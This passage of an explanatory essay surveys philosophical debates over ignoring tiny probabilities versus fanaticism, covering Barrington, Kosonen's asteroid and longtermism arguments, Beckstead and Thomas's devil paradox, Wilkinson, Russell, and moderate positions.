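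She must also assume that wonderful lives are superior, meaning that no number of mediocre lives can be as good as enough wonderful ones. In *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, Barrington (2022) objects to combining this assumption with discounting. He sets the threshold at one in a million and counts a life as great if its welfare is 80 or more, on a scale where heaven is 100 and hell is −100. The following table compares two prospects for one person.

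| States | Total probability | Prospect 1 | Prospect 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state exactly at the threshold | 0.000001 | 80 | just under 80 |
| A million states, each just below the threshold | 0.999 | hell | heaven |
| One remaining state | 0.000999 | hell | just under 80 |

The discounter ignores each of the million states because each one's probability, taken alone, is too low. In the two remaining states, only Prospect 1 offers a great life, and by the assumption of superiority nothing else matters. The discounter therefore chooses near-certain hell over near-certain heaven. Barrington shows that the same result holds when each outcome contains an enormous number of people.

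The million states have this effect only if the agent discounts states one by one. A tail discounter would trim a probability of one in a million from each end of Prospect 2, keep nearly all of the probability of heaven, and choose that prospect. Barrington grants that a rule based on the overall probability of a great life would avoid the problem, though he doubts that anyone has worked out such a rule. But a milder version of his objection applies however the agent discounts. If great lives are superior and the threshold is one in a million, then a chance slightly above one in a million of a life at 80, and otherwise no life at all, is better than the certainty of a life at 79.99, which is hard to believe.

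### Many unlikely defences

In Kosonen's asteroid case, an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many people can each launch a defence system, at a small cost and with a minute chance of success. If each system has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, then 60,000 of them have about a 95 per cent chance of stopping the asteroid. But an operator who uses Buffon's threshold, and ignores the state in which their own attempt makes the difference, counts only the cost. If all the operators reason like this, nobody launches and the asteroid almost certainly hits.

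Voting raises the same problem. One vote hardly ever decides an election, and a standard reason for voting anyway is that the benefit would be huge if it did. Discounters can't use that reason when the chance of deciding the election is below their threshold.

A tail discounter may do better, depending on what they expect the others to do. If they expect tens of thousands of launches, their own launch slightly raises a chance of survival that is already substantial, so they count the increase, as they do with the even chance of a prize. If they expect no one else to launch, the whole chance of survival lies in the tail, so they do not launch either.

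Kosonen argues that discounters need a principle she calls Collective Difference-Making, which says that an agent should consider the choices other people face and ask whether all of them together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. An agent can apply it by reasoning as though one person faced everybody's choices in sequence, which extends Smith and Monton's reply from one life to many. The principle doesn't require anyone to pay Pascal's mugger. Even if a googolplex of people met him, their chances would not add up, because they all depend on whether he has magical powers. The chances do add up in the asteroid case, because the defences succeed or fail independently.

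It is less clear why an individual should care what the group could achieve. A reader's comment under *Summary*, a forum post summarizing Kosonen's work on this subject, argues that a utilitarian has no reason to, because utilitarians rank the options open to them by how much welfare each would produce, and those options don't include what thousands of other people could do.

Kosonen suggests several justifications, two of which the commenter considers compatible with utilitarianism. Under rule consequentialism, people should follow the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results, and a rule of launching would save the Earth. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best expected results, given that they choose it. If the operators think alike, one operator's launch is evidence that the others will launch too. This justification works only if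 the evidence is strong, and the commenter doubts that it usually is.

### The far future

Kosonen uses the same principle to defend longtermism, the view that in our most important decisions, our acts' expected effects on the value of the world lie mainly in the far future. Longtermists often recommend reducing the risk of human extinction, because even a slight reduction could be worth an enormous number of future lives. This looks like reasoning that discounting is meant to block. She answers three objections.

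One objection is that extinction and similar catastrophes are too unlikely to count. Kosonen replies that published estimates of their probability are well above any reasonable threshold. In 2020, for instance, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 6. Specifying each catastrophe down to the hour would bring its probability below the threshold, but a fine enough description does that to any outcome. Tail Discounting doesn't ignore extinction either, if there are appreciable chances of both better and worse futures.

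Another objection is that the future is too small once we ignore remote possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. In Kosonen's comparison, donating $10,000 to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, saves about 2.5 lives. Donating it to pandemic prevention lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 50 trillion, which does more good if more than 125 trillion people would otherwise live in the future. With 11 billion people alive at a time, each living for 80 years, humanity would need to last about 900,000 years to reach that number. That is slightly less than the average lifespan of a hominin species, so this part of her case doesn't depend on space travel. Asteroid detection is harder to justify, because humanity would need to last about 600 million years.

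The third objection concerns the donor's influence. The table gives her 2022 estimates of how much a donation reduces the chance of catastrophe over the next hundred years, and the reduction that the same assumptions imply for a full programme.

| Cause | $10,000 donation | Full programme |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33 quadrillion | 1 in 300 billion, for $1.2 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 1 in 2.2 million, for $250 billion |
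| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100,000, for $1 billion |

At the same rate, a donation of $4,000, roughly the cost of saving one life with bednets, has about a 1 in 125 trillion chance of averting extinction by pandemic. This is sixteen times Monton's threshold, so he would have to count it. Buffon's threshold is 12.5 billion times larger than this chance, so Buffon would ignore the chance and buy the bednets.

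Kosonen replies that if Collective Difference-Making is correct, donors should consider what they can achieve together, and she thinks their joint chance is too large to ignore. If the principle is incorrect, discounters have no answer to the asteroid case, and discounting is too implausible to undermine longtermism.

How well this works depends on the threshold. Monton's is low enough that every full programme in the table counts, including asteroid detection, which a single $10,000 donor would have to ignore. No programme meets Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. Even spending $250 billion on pandemics reduces the risk by less than a two-hundredth of that. Kosonen describes her AI figure as conservative, and a higher estimate could exceed Buffon's threshold, but on the numbers she uses, a follower of Buffon can ignore every programme even after adding up all the donors' contributions.

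Kosonen acknowledges that Collective Difference-Making also has a drawback. It makes whether an operator should try to stop the asteroid depend on how many others face a similar choice, wherever they are. She imagines a set of planets, each with its own approaching asteroid and a single unlikely defence. If the inhabitants consider only their own planet, no one launches and every planet is lost, whereas at least one would probably survive if everyone launched. To get the better result, people have to base their decisions on what strangers in other galaxies are facing, even though nothing they do can affect those strangers.

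Nobody knows how many strangers face similar choices. An agent might think there is only a tiny probability that the universe contains a vast number of them. If the agent ignores that possibility, they will count the group as small and be justified in ignoring tiny chances, but if they take it seriously, they will count the group as vast and should no longer ignore such chances. The principle therefore supports whichever assumption they start with. And if the group is large enough, they may never discount anything, which would leave them with the expected utility theory that Monton wanted to avoid.

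## Why do some philosophers prefer fanaticism to ignoring tiny probabilities?

Few philosophers find fanaticism attractive in itself, and those who accept it mostly think the alternatives are worse. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) introduces the choice with a story. A dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999^2, then a thousand with probability 0.999^3, and so on. Each trade makes the prize ten times larger and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with about a 1 in 5 sextillion (5 followed by 21 zeros) chance of working, and dies that night.

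Each trade looks like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory must do one of three things:

- **Be timid:** at some point, refuse a slight drop in probability however much the prize grows.
- **Be reckless:** accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is their word for being fanatical.
- **Give up transitivity:** hold that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

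They find all three hard to believe and do not choose between them. Nicolausian discounters who want to avoid cyclic preferences have to be timid.

Suppose the dying person uses Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion and values every year equally. They accept the first 35,214 trades, which leaves their chance of winning just above the threshold. They refuse the next trade because it would take their chance just below, and they would still refuse if the devil offered any larger finite prize. Both decisions look wrong. They have given up a certain year of life for a ticket that almost certainly fails, which is the sort of choice Monton wanted to prevent. They then turn down an immensely larger prize to avoid lowering their chance by about 1 in 2 quintillion.

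Considering all the tickets together doesn't help, because under the rule ticket 35,214 is the best. A higher threshold only makes the person stop sooner. With Buffon's threshold, they stop after 9,205 trades, with about a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving the night. To stop while the ticket was still more likely to work than not, they would need a threshold of about one half.

Beckstead and Thomas also describe a case in which the agent risks less. A raffle gives a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Under a proposed change, a winning ticket would save 10,000 lives 99 per cent of the time and 999 lives otherwise. At worst, the change would save one fewer life. But if a tail discounter's threshold is 9.95 per cent, trimming removes the whole 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and leaves a 0.05 per cent chance of saving 999. Trimming the original raffle leaves a 0.05 per cent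 chance of saving 1,000, so the discounter rejects the change.

One reply is that the threshold is vague. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, compares the devil's offers to the puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, no 0.1 per cent drop seems to make a probability negligible, but it doesn't follow that no probability is negligible. This explains why any exact stopping point seems arbitrary, but it doesn't improve the ticket the person ends up with. A chance of one in a million is clearly above any threshold close to Monton's, so they will trade at least that far and almost certainly die that night.

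### Wilkinson's arguments for fanaticism

Wilkinson (*In Defense of Fanaticism*, 2022) argues that we should accept the reckless option, at least in moral decisions. He imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. He shares the intuition that the donor should save the life, but thinks rejecting fanaticism has stranger consequences. He assumes that a world's value is the total value of the lives in it, though he thinks similar arguments work on other views.

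Wilkinson's opening argument resembles the devil's offers. Its main premise, Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some fixed percentage by which we can always reduce the probability of a prize and make up for it with a larger prize. If betterness is transitive, repeated reductions then lead to fanaticism. A discounter who keeps transitivity must reject Minimal Trade-Offs, because on their view no larger prize can make up for a reduction that takes the probability below the threshold. Wilkinson concedes that rejecting it might be only a minor drawback.

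Wilkinson then adds Scale Independence, the premise that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same number doesn't change which is better. People who put a ceiling on utility have to reject this. Discounters can accept it, but they then become extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability. They prefer one extra happy minute at a probability just above Monton's threshold to a googol happy years at a probability just below it, although a tiny increase in the second probability would reverse their preference. They must therefore reject Wilkinson's assumption that such a trivial difference cannot matter so much.

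Fanatics are also sensitive to the small difference between zero and a tiny probability. Wilkinson answers that going from impossible to possible is a difference in kind. He has a point, but a vague threshold makes the discounter's position less odd too, because the choice no longer changes at an exact probability.

The remaining arguments concern events that a decision cannot affect. How well the ancient Egyptians lived should make no difference to which charity we support today. Barrett uses this example, where each column has a probability of 0.2, standing in for a tiny probability, and each number is a count of happy lives.

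| Option | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Background | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky plus background | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Safe plus background | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

A tail discounter with a threshold of 0.2 prefers Safe, which they value at 1, to Risky, which they value at 0. They switch to Risky once they include the background lives, which their choice doesn't affect, because both options are then worth 3 after trimming and the tiebreaker favours Risky. Stochastic dominance also requires choosing Risky, because the two totals have the same possible results with the same probabilities, except that Risky has 1,000 where Safe has 5.

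In this example, the background is empty exactly when the gamble pays off, which would be an odd coincidence. But Wilkinson gets the same reversal when the background is unrelated to the gamble, as long as the agent's uncertainty about it is spread widely enough. With uncertainty that wide, one guaranteed extra life barely changes the chance of reaching any given total, and a small chance of a vast number of lives changes it more.

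Suppose instead that the agent is uncertain how well people lived in the Bronze Age civilization of the Indus Valley, and that years of research would settle the question. Whatever the answer, the agent would then add the same known amount to every outcome and would no longer think the risky option better. They know this in advance, but must prefer the risky option until they do the research. Wilkinson considers this the most absurd result. To accept it, a tail discounter has to reject the premise that if an option would not be better whatever one learned, it is not better now. Discounters who look only at the gains and losses each option brings avoid both reversals, but they have to reject stochastic dominance.

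Wilkinson also questions the intuition against fanaticism. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict when the chance of a false fingerprint match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1 per cent risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. These findings show that people ignore chances they ought to count, but not that they ought to count every chance. Barrett adds that he opposes fanaticism more strongly the more he thinks about it.

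Wilkinson grants that Monton's worry about ending up poor and on death's door has force when people are deciding about their own lives, which are too short for long shots to pay off. But he argues that what matters morally is how the whole world goes, and that enough people make decisions that some of the long shots will succeed.

### The costs of fanaticism

Fanatics have to accept some strange results too. For any prize, there is a second so large that a fanatic prefers an even chance of it to the first for certain, a third so large that a fanatic prefers a one-in-four chance of it to the second for certain, and so on. Beckstead and Thomas combine these prizes into a generalized St Petersburg game, which for a fanatic is better than every prize it could pay. This conflicts with the principle that one prospect is better than another if it is better than all the other's possible outcomes,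 because the game would then be better than itself. Tail discounters avoid this problem, but a fanatic can avoid it only by giving up transitivity or statewise dominance.

The same feature exposes fanatics to a money pump. Suppose utility equals money, and a fanatic holds a ticket for the St Petersburg game. After seeing the result, they will be able to exchange their winnings for a ticket to a new game, for a $2 fee. They know they will make the exchange, because any prize they win will be finite and so worth less to them than a new game. If a trader offers to cancel the exchange in advance for $1, they accept, because they would rather pay $1 for the present game than $2 for an identical one. Yet they could have turned down both offers and kept the original ticket for free. This money pump requires a game with no largest prize, whereas the one against discounters needs only three finite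 outcomes.

Infinite goods are a more practical problem. If a tiny chance of some finite prize is better than a given sure good, the same chance of an infinite prize must be better too. A fanatic therefore prefers any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilization that correctly believes, with near certainty, that infinite value is unattainable. It can use its resources to build a utopia or to keep looking for infinite value. If its people are fanatics, they will probably keep looking forever, because they will never be completely certain that the search is hopeless.

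In everyday life the advice might be less extreme, since helping humanity survive is plausibly a good way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But the reasons would still be peculiar. The main reason not to smoke would be the chance of living until somebody discovers how to provide infinite value, and avoiding lung cancer would matter little by comparison. A tail discounter can ignore infinite goods if their total probability is below the threshold, but not if they think they have a one per cent chance of Heaven, like Pascal in the earlier example.

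Even people who doubt fanaticism may find it hard to avoid. Some philosophers think we should treat uncertainty about moral theories like any other uncertainty, and maximize expected utility across the theories we find credible. Beckstead and Thomas point out that an agent's overall utility is then a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory. If utility has no upper limit in one theory, the sum has none either, so even the slightest credence in a fanatical theory makes the agent fanatical. They note that this could be taken as an objection to handling moral uncertainty this way. The result assumes that every theory in the sum maximizes expected utility, so it doesn't directly cover someone undecided between fanaticism and Nicolausian discounting.

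### Russell's results and Wilkinson's reply

Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that the general principles behind the Egypt and Indus Valley arguments also count against fanaticism. One is Separability, which says that adding the same background to two options never changes which is better. If the values of lives add up, Separability is inconsistent with stochastic dominance, whether or not fanaticism is true.

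In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson gives a simple version of the proof. In option H, someone plays a St Petersburg game for happy lives if a coin lands heads, and gets nothing if it lands tails. Option T is the same with heads and tails reversed. H and T offer the same chances of the same results, so they are equally good. Wilkinson then adds H as the background to both.

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
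|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H plus H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T plus H | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

H plus H doubles every prize but pays nothing on tails, while T plus H provides one ordinary game however the coin lands. T plus H is clearly better, although H and T were equally good before the background H was added to each.

The Indus Valley argument relies on the premise that an option is not better now if it would not be better no matter what one learned. This premise leads to a similar conflict. Russell considers two independent St Petersburg-style games, one with slightly better prizes. Stochastic dominance implies that the game with the better prizes is better. But once a player learns which prize that game gave, its value is finite, and a fanatic would prefer the other game, still unplayed. This holds for every possible prize, so the premise implies that the game with the better prizes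 is not better. Anyone who accepts both the premise and stochastic dominance must therefore reject fanaticism, which Wilkinson used them to support.

Russell does not conclude that fanaticism is false. He shows that a restricted form of Separability, covering only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, is consistent with stochastic dominance and still supports fanaticism. But he suspects that any reason to accept the restricted form is equally a reason to accept the general one.

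Wilkinson replies with a different restriction, applying Separability only to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options, so that learning how one turned out gives no information about the other. This excludes the case of H and T, where the same coin settles both the options and the background, but it still covers ancient Egypt and so still leads to fanaticism. He defends the restricted principle by observing that, whatever the agent learns about an independent background, they face the same two options as before with a fixed amount added to each outcome. In Russell's pair of games, by contrast, learning the result changes how the options compare.

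This is a better reason than wanting to avoid the contradiction, but the restricted principle is still very strong. Wilkinson acknowledges that, combined with stochastic dominance, it implies almost every verdict of expected value theory, including that a one-in-two chance of saving three people is better than saving one for certain. Anyone who thinks caution about risk is sometimes reasonable therefore has grounds to reject the principle that don't depend on tiny probabilities, and a tail discounter can reject it on the same grounds.

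### Positions in between

Barrett concludes that the conflict between Separability and stochastic dominance is a problem for everyone and gives fanatics no advantage. He defends moderation, his term for any view that rejects fanaticism, and is most attracted to discounting small chances of making a large difference. Suppose a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of producing 10^27 happy lives, and there is a one per cent chance that the 10^27 lives will exist anyway. A tail discounter funds the research, as with the even chance of a prize. Barrett's preferred rule favours saving the 1,000 lives, because the research is so unlikely to make a difference. His rule, like Kosonen's baseline rule, sometimes violates stochastic dominance.

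Tarsney prefers a view he calls permissivism, on which rationality requires neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical preferences. He suggests that an agent can avoid the cycles that Quantile Discounting produces by having incomplete preferences, with no settled view about many of the gambles, and letting each choice commit them for the future. On the three-slot wheel described earlier, such an agent begins with a guaranteed four years and prefers that to a guaranteed three. They can accept the first two swaps but must refuse the third, because accepting it would contradict the preferences they have built up.

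This prevents a guaranteed loss, but the agent may still do badly. After two swaps, they have two years in two of the slots and six in the other. On the wheel with 10,000 slots, they could accept 9,999 swaps, giving up a guaranteed 10,001 years for a 1 in 10,000 chance of 20,000 years and 9,999 years otherwise. They would almost certainly end up worse off. Tarsney admits that going this far might be unreasonable, but thinks it is not obviously irrational.

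Other philosophers would ignore some remote possibilities for reasons besides their low probability. Rethink Priorities defends an approach that ignores possibilities when the evidence for them is too weak. Martin Smith (not the Nicholas J. J. Smith who proposed Truncation) considers how abnormal a possibility is, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. Either approach could let Pascal keep his money, since he has almost no evidence that the mugger has magical powers, and such powers would need a great deal of explanation. The St Petersburg game is harder for both approaches, because the evidence about a fair coin is excellent and fifty tails in a row need no more explanation than any other sequence of fifty tosses.
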